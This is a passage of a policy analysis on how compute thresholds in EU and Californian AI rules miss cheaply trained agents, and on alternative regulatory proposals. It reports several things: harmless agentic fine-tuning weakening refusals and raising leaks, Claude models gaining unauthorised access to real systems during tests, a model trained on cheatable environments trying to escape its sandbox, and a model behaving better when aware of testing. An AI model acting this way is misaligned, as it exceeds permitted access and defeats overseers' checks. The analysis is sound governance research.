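Premise 3 correctly identifies compute as the trigger for most of these duties, but the compute that counts includes agentic training as well as pretraining. The unqualified conclusion that registration misses the making of agents is therefore too broad.

The gap in compute-based registration is clearest for agents that outsiders train from released models with little compute. Nobody has to file anything about that training, whether or not the base model is already on a register. California's rules also don't cover agents from leading laboratories when the model's training compute stays below 10^26 operations. SWE-2 can't be classified under the EU rules without its compute figures.

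The conclusion is wrong about large runs in the EU. A company that trains someone else's model at the scale of Composer 2 probably has to file a notification, as does a laboratory whose agentic training takes its own model past 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification covers the agent, but the developer doesn't have to identify it as an agent. A laboratory that later builds agents from a base model it has already registered files no new notification.

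The EU's separate register of high-risk systems does not reliably fill these gaps, because registration depends on a system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of agentic systems can be especially hard to determine. Among the documents that California's SB 53 and the EU's notification rule require, SB 53's transparency report is the most likely to show that a model is an agent, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

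## Telling a service from an agent

Even if a filing identified a model as an agent, an official might still want to know what sort of agent it is. An agent that pursues broad aims for months raises different concerns from one that fixes a reported bug and then stops. Drexler (2019) drew a similar distinction years before the current agents appeared, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described advanced AI as a growing set of services that perform tasks for clients, including developing new services, and objected to picturing it as a single mind with goals of its own.

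### Drexler's two kinds of system

Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. Extensive knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry may improve its translations, but it doesn't give the system a goal beyond translating the text. Drexler therefore treats a system's capabilities and its goals as separate questions.

The opposite of a service is a unified agent with broad, lasting goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would lead such an agent to the same subgoals, including preserving itself and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but argues that those subgoals would only waste resources for a system with a bounded task.

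A model that works over many steps with tools can still be a service in this sense, and Drexler expected some services to be task-oriented agents. The two kinds differ in four respects:

| | Service | Unified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A client's request, with a recognisable end | Whatever advances its goals |
| Duration | One job | Indefinite |
| Scope of action | What the job requires | Anything within reach that helps |
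| Goals | Finish this job at a reasonable cost | Lasting aims for the state of the world |

A system given a narrow task can still act broadly. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system told only to play the best possible chess could have reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler also concedes that there is no clear boundary between agents and non-agents.

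### Three products

A bug-fixing service fits the first column well. It receives one report about blank dates, works in a disposable container and stops when it submits its fix or reaches a step limit. If its operator also gave it open internet access and the company's passwords, its scope of action would grow, though its task and goals would stay the same.

A coding assistant that runs for days is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks it to move a company's software to a new database. The job has a client and an end, so by Drexler's definition it is a service. But until the job is done, the assistant has some reason to avoid interruption and to obtain more computing power, because both would help it finish. If the user instead asks it to keep the software running well, the job never ends, although the daily work may be much the same.

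A general computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, so its tools hardly limit what it can do. It provides a service when asked to book a train ticket, but a request to make a business grow gives it a goal with no natural limit in scope or time. One of Drexler's examples of danger is a similar system, with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts.

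The same weights could handle both requests, so Drexler's distinction applies to a model together with its instructions and permissions, but a register of models would record only the model.

### The same recipe

The update rule for agentic post-training is the same whether the task is a ten-step repair or a month of running a simulated company. Drexler regarded reinforcement learning as a tool for building services. He pointed out that the reward guides training, and that the finished system need not seek it.

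Drexler also expected optimisation to keep services narrow. He argued that training that penalises resource use will strip out abilities the task does not need, just as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. Agentic post-training applies little of that pressure. Penalties like Cognition's apply to the cost of a rollout, but they don't penalise a model of fixed size for keeping unused skills in its weights. They also don't penalise damage outside the task, although Drexler wanted the objective to include it.

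Drexler doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would have a compelling advantage. Frontier laboratories now do something close to that.

### How far narrow training spreads

Wei and colleagues trained their SWE-RL model only on software data, yet it also improved at mathematics, general language understanding, writing functions, using code libraries and reasoning about code. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama model they started from worse on average across these five areas. But SWE-RL was not an agent, so the result is more about reasoning than agency.

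Transfer between agent tasks looks much weaker. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen chat models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one environment at a time, then tested each of them in all five. They used the same reinforcement learning method throughout. The larger model's scores changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
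|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks in a simulated home | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving through a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Across both model sizes, the average gain was 46 points in the training environment and about 3 in other environments. Some changes in other environments were much larger. The 7-billion-weight model's shopping score rose from 29% to 47% after training on search, but fell to 10% when the model was trained in the grid world instead.

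Within one environment, training on easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones from 17% to 78%. Xi and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of environments gave strong results across all of them, so a developer can make a broad agent by training it on a broad range of tasks.

Some environments may teach more general skills than others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training transfers better from environments that give the agent rich information and demand complex planning. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer from mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, and very little from abstract logic. If that holds for larger models, a coding agent is more likely to pick up other skills than an agent trained on puzzles.

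Evidence on specialised coding models is more limited. The small Qwen model's command-line skill seemed to depend partly on the tools it had trained with. Cursor describes Composer 2 as a coding specialist, from which we can infer what the company trained it to do, but not which of Kimi's other abilities it kept.

In most of Xi and colleagues' runs, scores outside the training environment held steady or rose slightly, so narrow training generally did not remove other abilities, contrary to what Drexler expected. A specialist agent built from a general model may therefore still be able to do many things its developer never trained it to do.

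### Harmless tasks and refusals

Training can also change which requests a model will carry out. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples of web browsing and coding, then gave them harmful tasks. This was supervised training, without reinforcement learning. On web tasks, the three open models changed like this:

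| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

A model can complete more harmful tasks because it refuses less or because it has become more competent. Lost refusals can explain at most 24 points of Llama's 38-point increase. Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks, so competence must explain its increase. On coding tasks, all five models refused less after training. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

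Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) got a different result with reinforcement learning in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, where they trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless questions with a search tool. On ordinary harmful requests, the trained Qwen model scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the original. Under a simple test prompt, however, the trained models made far more harmful searches than the originals did, a change that a standard refusal test would have missed.

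Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, studied how models act during a task rather than whether they refuse requests. In each run, she fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of tool use, then tested the resulting model in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. It leaked in 15.5% after training on harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 7.3% after training on a public tool-use dataset. Neither harmless dataset increased blackmail, which the study also measured. The leak figures come from a single prompt, and Dixit does not claim that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

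Based on these studies, harmless agentic training can probably weaken a model's safeguards, though it may not always do so. Most of the models were small, and none of the training included the safety work that a large laboratory would add.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has reported evidence from much larger models, disclosing in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that imperfect quality control of reinforcement learning environments "may have contributed". During a month-long freeze that spring, the company had flagged more than 10% of its production environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

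To test the suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several released Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause this behavior, but not that they caused the July incidents.

A later Anthropic assessment of four incidents attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted signs that they were on the real internet. The company found no definitive root cause for this in its training. By December it sounded more certain. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan wrote that there was evidence that flawed environments had been one cause of recent incidents.

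The incidents also expose a weakness in Drexler's distinction. Each model had the bounded task of finding a hidden piece of text, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it. Yet the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models acted far outside the exercise. Like Minsky's chess player, they had the task and goals of a service but a scope of action closer to a unified agent's.

### What a compute total leaves out

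A compute total is almost no guide to any of this. Dixit's datasets were of similar size, so training on each took roughly the same computing, yet the leak rate ranged from 7.3% to 24.9% and was highest after training on records that included harmful actions. Yang, Padarha and colleagues restored their models' search safety by adding a penalty during training, which took only 0.3% more computing. More reinforcement learning can even improve conduct because, as Kaplan notes, this stage also teaches models to be honest and harmless.

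A very large compute total makes long, varied agentic training more plausible. To learn more, an official would need to know the mix of training tasks, because breadth of skill depends heavily on it. The maximum rollout length would show whether the model had practised tasks lasting minutes or days, and a list of tools would show what it had learned to act on.

Even a full description of the training would not establish how the finished model behaves, so someone would have to test it using real tools, preferably in more than one scaffold. Dixit found that scores on four general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts in all the fine-tuned models, so the scores did not distinguish the leakier ones. Anthropic's checks before release did not lead it to expect misconduct as serious as that in the incidents.

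### Keeping a capable model within bounds

Drexler's defenders can reply that a generally capable model can still be a service. An operator can give it one job, a few tools and a time limit, then start afresh for the next client. Safeguards outside the weights can also help. Hahm and colleagues used software to start each of the model's responses with a short phrase, which greatly increased refusals of harmful tasks and reduced performance on harmless ones by only 1.8%.

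The reply is sound where the limits hold. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but a misconfiguration left the connection open and the models used it. With an open model, anyone who downloads the weights can remove the limits, choose other tools and set a task with no end. A bounded deployment is therefore a reason to treat one operator's product as a service, but not every copy of the model.

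## Proposals to change the count

A compute total does not show whether a model is an agent, and a small reinforcement learning run that turns a model into one barely changes the total. Many supporters of compute thresholds can accept both points because they never meant the total to measure danger. Others would change what the total includes or add a second limit.

### Thresholds as a first filter

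Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter, and then using tests and risk assessments to decide what a developer has to do. Pistillo and Villalobos also defend compute thresholds as a first filter, calling them simple and clean but imprecise. They count about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model above 10^26. An authority can examine 20 models, but not every fine-tuned version of every open model.

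Closer examination corrects the mistake with modest effort when the filter picks out a harmless model, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter passes over. The defence therefore works much better for false alarms than for misses, and a dangerous agent made with little compute would be a miss.

A supporter can reply that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. An authority that examines those models would learn about such abilities before outsiders can reproduce them cheaply, even if it never hears of the outsiders' runs. That would give governments time to prepare, though it wouldn't tell them who has built what. This approach also works only if the leading models are above the threshold.

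If budgets for reinforcement learning keep rising as they have, the leading agents will cross every current compute threshold without any change in the law.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP counts against applying this argument to the American thresholds. The argument is stronger in Europe, where such a model can still be several times over the threshold.

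Compute budgets are growing, but better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold can cover one model and exempt an equally capable successor. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that pretraining methods new in 2026 make compute about three times as effective. He reasons that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26.

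One proposal is to lower the threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. This would cover many more leading models while leaving out universities and start-ups. But it would not cover an outsider's small training run such as DeepSWE's, whose total compute is below 10^25 FLOP even with the base model included.

### A lower threshold for models that can use more computing

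Training totals exclude the compute a finished model uses when it runs. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this could undermine compute thresholds altogether. More running compute can improve performance by letting a reasoning model write a longer chain of thought or an agent take more steps. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats each tenfold increase in running compute as equivalent to a roughly fivefold increase in pretraining compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP.

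A regulator could add the compute used to run a model to the total, but that amount depends on the user. Ord points out that the present thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while this one would have to regulate dangerous uses. He tentatively suggests a second training threshold instead. The rules would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model pretrained with more than some lower amount, such as 10^24, if post-training had taught it to benefit from heavy computing at run time.

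Under the lower threshold, the amount of post-training does not matter, so the proposal could cover even a run that used very little compute. Agentic post-training teaches a model to work productively for dozens or hundreds of steps, which is one way to use more compute. DeepSWE, which Together AI trained from Qwen3-32B, would qualify because Qwen3-32B's pretraining took about seven times the lower threshold. Alibaba's original Qwen3-32B would qualify too, because it could already reason at length. To require a separate filing for DeepSWE, lawmakers would also need a rule on who reports changes to a model that is already covered.

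Ord concedes that the proposal adds complexity and leaves fewer clear cutoffs. A developer can calculate whether pretraining passed 10^24 FLOP, but how well a model uses extra computing is a matter of degree.

The lower threshold would also cover some very small models. If Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP for the version with 4 billion weights and 1.7 × 10^24 for the version with 8 billion. The larger version can run on a good home computer. If a school turned it into a maths tutor that reasons at length, the same rules would apply to the tutor as to a hacking agent.

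### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to settle whether fine-tuning counted under the 2023 US executive order on AI. They worried that a developer whose model was trained with just under 10^26 operations could improve it by fine-tuning, instead of training a larger one from scratch, and never have to report it. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

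Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations uses 13% as much compute, so it would not count, and the official total would stay at 9 × 10^25. Fine-tuning that takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations uses 17% as much, so it would count, and the total of 1.05 × 10^26 would pass the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos set the 15% limit just above 14.4%, the level at which they had found a significant gain in general performance. They also compare three families of fine-tuned models, including Google's mathematics model Minerva, with their base models. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute in all three, and they note that it can significantly affect performance on narrow tasks. Their evidence therefore suggests that 15% is too high for specialist agents.

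DeepSWE's training used about 0.2% as much compute as its base model's, so it would have to be about 80 times larger to count under a 15% rule. The EU and California already count fine-tuning of any size, so the rule would leave out some compute they now count. It would be stricter only if it replaced the EU's one-third rule, because a modifier could then use only about half as much compute before becoming a provider.

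The ratio would have to be below 0.2% to cover DeepSWE. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at about 1%, and by that figure a ratio that low would also cover most ordinary projects.

### Giving post-training more weight

A regulator could also count each operation of post-training several times:

C_weighted = C_pre + w × C_post

The weighted count is C_pre + w × C_post, where C_pre is the pretraining compute, C_post is the post-training compute, and w is the weight. With w = 1, this is the ordinary total. DeepSWE's ordinary total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU's threshold, and its post-training used only 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the weight would have to be about 230 for the model to pass the threshold. At that weight, the same base model would also pass if it were trained for polite conversation with the same amount of compute.

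Nobody has agreed on how to weight post-training compute because its value varies so much. A tiny reinforcement learning run nearly doubled DeepSWE's score on bug fixing, but reinforcement learning added little to SWE-Master, which had already learned from stronger models. A weight that suited one skill or starting model would be badly wrong for another.

Conversion rates for other techniques are just as uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold saving when a developer reuses a model, for example by distillation. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they give a range of 20 to 76%.

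Pistillo and Villalobos's figures imply that running a model with ten times the compute is worth increasing its training compute by a factor of about three to ten. Ord's example model, trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute, could therefore count as anything from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

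An early draft of California's SB 1047 set a compute threshold that would have fallen automatically as training became more efficient. It covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and the final version of the bill used fixed amounts.

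### A separate limit on post-training

A separate limit on post-training would make the size of the base model irrelevant. Such limits appear mainly in plans for an international treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has proposed one such agreement, called Plan S. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) names it as one of two lasting regimes that a temporary slowdown could allow time to set up.

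If a treaty set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training runs, DeepSeek-R1's training, at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would break it, and Composer 2.5's would exceed it more than a hundredfold. DeepSWE's would fall below it by a factor of nearly eight. With a limit of 10^22 FLOP, whether DeepSWE's training complied would depend on the method of estimation, since the hardware estimate is above the limit and the token estimate is below it. Distillation could stay far below either limit, as the training of SWE-agent-LM-32B did.

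Inspectors would also have to find the runs. BackslashN notes that Plan A, another proposed agreement, relies on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit new algorithms. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that smaller clusters may be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and thinks a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. His reply concerns training from scratch, and someone who starts from released weights needs far less compute.

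Larsen and Dean propose to stop counting the computing used in single training runs. Companies would instead disclose how they divide their computing, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%. The cap would include reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments, so nobody would have to decide which model they belong to. But the plan is for AI companies, and a university team or a small firm could continue as before.

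### The dispute over pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 to limit what pretraining achieves instead of how much compute it uses. According to the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Stopping at a limit would be voluntary, and the proposal would not require developers to file anything, although a law could use the same measure for registration.

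Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method. For this reason, a commentator from the testing group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls loss a much better guide than compute alone. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki himself named four difficulties with the idea, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026): loss is hard to compare between companies, it has no direct link to tests that developers can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Several of Pachocki's colleagues at OpenAI added that the idea was not a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim.

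Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Developers could also game a measure based on loss and give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. 机器之心 gives some of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the test text become less like the training data. Each can make the loss look worse without weakening the model that reinforcement learning produces.

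Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. They might move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan thinks that route may be less safe. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the same post-training process and scored their misbehaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two in between. He calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

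On the other side, he acknowledges that OpenAI's models become harder to monitor as loss falls, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will also improve.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Kaplan's concerns, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that the unused methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump when the limit ends. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing base model into an AI that does AI research better than people. They still support a limit on loss as part of a larger scheme, provided competent outsiders check for gaming.

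Pachocki and Kaplan both want several measurements, so they disagree less about loss than about what happens if only pretraining has a limit. Kaplan's objection is decisive for turning models into agents, because an outsider can give a released model any amount of agentic training without changing the base model's pretraining loss. A pretraining limit could still help indirectly by keeping stronger base models from reaching outsiders.

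### Which changes would reach a cheap agent

Chip rental costs give a rough idea of how many harmless projects each limit would cover. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 and 10^23 about $140,000.

| Change | Would it cover DeepSWE? | Harmless projects it would also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 for large developers | No | Few, all at large companies |
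| Threshold of 10^24 for models trained to use heavy computing | Yes, if modifiers must report | Most reasoning models with 8 billion weights or more |
| Counting fine-tuning above 15% | No | Few |
| Weight of 230 for post-training | Yes | Most fine-tuning of models like Qwen3-32B |
| Post-training limit of 10^23 | No | Those spending more than about $140,000 on a run |
| Post-training limit of 10^22 | Possibly | Those spending more than about $14,000 on a run |
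| Limit on pretraining loss | No | No post-training projects |

A limit low enough to reach DeepSWE would thus also cover ordinary work by universities and small firms. The burden on them would depend on what the rules required. A short notification like the EU's, with a compute figure and an explanation, would take a university team little time, whereas a full risk assessment could end the project. But officials still couldn't tell from thousands of compute figures which models were agents.

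Ord's proposal has an advantage here because its lower threshold depends partly on what the post-training taught the model. Lawmakers could narrow that condition to training on multi-step tasks with tools. This would exclude the maths tutor and most chat models, but it would still cover every harmless bug-fixing agent above 10^24 FLOP. It would also rely on developers to report themselves, since a customer who rents 64 chips for six days is unlikely to attract attention.

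## Proposals that do not rest on training compute

Lawmakers could attach duties to what a model can do, the company that develops it, how long the model acts without supervision, or the suppliers that make its training possible.

### Testing the finished model

The EU can already classify a model as having systemic risk without relying on compute. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, and the European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". In principle, agentic training could therefore change a model's legal status however little compute it uses.

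According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also designate a model that it discovers without a notification. It must publish a list of these models. A provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

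However, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, designation is only for models whose capabilities or impact match those that the compute threshold captures. Besides autonomy and tools, the Commission considers the training data, the number of users and other factors. A bug-fixing agent like DeepSWE would probably not qualify. An agent that a small team had trained to break into networks might qualify, but the team would have the duties only if the Commission also decided that the team had changed the original model significantly.

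Before any of this can happen, someone has to know that the agent exists. The scientific panel can issue an alert only if at least a simple majority of its members agree, according to rules published on EUR-Lex. The alert must also give a point of contact for the model's provider, according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. The panel may well notice an agent that tops a public leaderboard but has little chance of noticing one that a team keeps private. Such an agent may be outside the Act anyway. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

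Even a small team could afford the computing for a test. Running an agent 64 times on each of 100 tasks takes 6,400 attempts, a sixteenth as many as DeepSWE's training took. Good tasks and people who can interpret the results are harder to find.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. A small team that never tests its agent for hacking ability, for example, would have nothing to report. A duty to test would prevent this, but the law would then need another way to decide who has to test.

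Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. According to Faisal, he proposes three measures for judging when laboratories should slow down:

- an overall capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors
- an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research

The capability score averages many skills, so a specialist agent might barely raise it. The evasion tests assume that someone is monitoring the model, which a small team may not do. The research measure covers progress inside a laboratory, so it would not register an outsider's agent.

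Acceleration of AI research and development is hard to measure even at a laboratory that cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on a high level of access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it.

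Evaluators who work inside a large laboratory can find out what needs testing. Kaplan wants outside auditors in that role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators and says Anthropic has already begun working with some. He had earlier called for them to have access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access could learn during training that a chat model was becoming an agent. But nobody could place an evaluator in every university group that downloads a model.

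### Regulating the developer

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding who is covered based on characteristics of the company. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and note that a law could count only spending on compute.

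Ball and Ramakrishnan base their proposal on financial regulation. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends on how its developer monitors, updates and protects it.

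This approach works well for a laboratory that turns its own models into agents. The developer would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. It would have to report whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product, so the EU's question of when further training produces a new model would not arise. A capable agent would also be covered even if its own training took less than 10^26 FLOP, which can exempt it under California's law.

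Larsen and Dean suggest records that could make such reports more informative. AI companies would log every workload with its chip-hours, type, model and data. Larsen and Dean's sample log includes an entry that names a set of reinforcement learning environments, which would give an auditor a much better clue to agentic training than a total in FLOP would. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

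A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Their argument is persuasive for the largest laboratories.

The answer does not help with small teams, which would fall outside the law without evading it. At the estimated $18,000 to $28,000 per run, a team could repeat DeepSWE's training more than 35,000 times in a year before spending $1 billion. Even Cursor might not have been covered. Its own training of Composer 2.5 would have cost about $22 million to $46 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, so whether the law covered it would have depended on its other research spending.

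Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They say that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. A second set of rules for smaller firms could work while only a manageable number of them had such models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this would last. Restrictions on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without international agreement.

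A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds meant to capture very large developers. Those developers would have to test their models, show how they had reduced the risks and answer to a government agency. The framework could apply to a laboratory's agent because of its capabilities, but it is aimed at the companies building the most capable models.

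### Limiting autonomous operation

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), an IBM researcher, proposes regulating agents by how far they act on their own, regardless of how they were made. He is mainly concerned with agents that could cause human extinction. He argues that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, and that a few actions in a row add little risk. But he thinks nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has optimised it towards a goal, so he would prohibit such sequences.

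In its simplest form, the rule sets a maximum number of consecutive actions, T. An agent may take T actions without human involvement if experience has shown that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. For example, if sequences of 50 actions have a long record of safe use, an authority could allow 51, collect evidence at that length, and later allow 52. More generally, a sequence may count as low-risk if it is similar enough to one with a very good record.

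The evidence for each extension would be weak. An agent that chooses among only ten actions at each step has 10^50 possible sequences of 50 steps, and the safety record would cover a tiny fraction of them. A different task or a more capable model could also lead the agent into untried sequences, so a good record with one agent would be little evidence that the next is safe.

Osogami prefers counting an agent's actions to counting the compute it uses when it runs. He argues that actions are easier to observe because developers define the possible actions in advance and the agent can record which ones it takes. Compute is harder to count when several agents work on a problem in parallel, when one agent reuses results that another computed earlier, or when an agent keeps learning during use, which makes training hard to separate from use.

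The proposal would require whoever ran an agent to respect the limit, but it would impose no duty on a small team for training a released model into one. This is an advantage because the limit would apply equally to agents made by reinforcement learning, distillation or a scaffold. It could also treat the same weights differently depending on whether they were used for a ten-step repair or to run a business for a month. In the long runs behind the Anthropic incidents, a limit would have required a human to step in earlier, although perhaps not before the models had left the exercise.

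Counting actions has some of the problems that Osogami finds in counting compute. One command can start a program that performs thousands of operations. An agent that reaches its limit could save its notes and hand the job to a second agent, and ten agents could take 100 steps each. An employee could restart the count by clicking "continue" every 50 steps without checking the agent's work. Developers would also have a reason to pack more into each step. Composer 2 learned to make several tool calls at once when its training penalised long rollouts, and a legal limit could have the same effect.

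A low limit would also interrupt harmless work. The median software-engineering rollout in the Microsoft AI chart took 249 turns, so a limit of 100 would have cut off more than half of those rollouts. A limit of several thousand turns would allow most such work, but it would also allow many cyberattacks.

Private use is the more serious difficulty. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor and control models in use, and finds that 15 already have their technical basis in commercial products. But that finding applies only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. Controls on a company's platform can survive fine-tuning that removes the ones built into the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine also controls the scaffold, and can delete the step counter.

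### Duties on suppliers

Small teams usually get their models from a supplier, and often their chips or a training service too. These suppliers can know a lot about a team's work. For example, Cursor used Fireworks' hosted platform to train Composer 2, so Fireworks was in a position to know during training which model Cursor was using.

A law could require hosted training services to report customers who train models on long tasks with tools. A service that generates the rollouts can see how many steps they take and which tools the model calls, although it may see less if the tasks run on the customer's own machines. The service could report to an authority during training, and the customer would have little to do. But the service would need a definition of agentic training, and customers might object to it inspecting their tasks, which can be trade secrets.

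*Beyond Training* describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require compute providers to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks must for their account holders. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also secure computing, keep records, check customers' claims and help to enforce the rules. Such oversight would work best for very large jobs. For a run the size of DeepSWE's, a provider that saw only the chips in use could not tell whether the customer was training an agent, fine-tuning a chatbot or simulating the weather. Hardware that identified the type of workload might narrow down the possibilities, but current regimes rely on developers' own figures.

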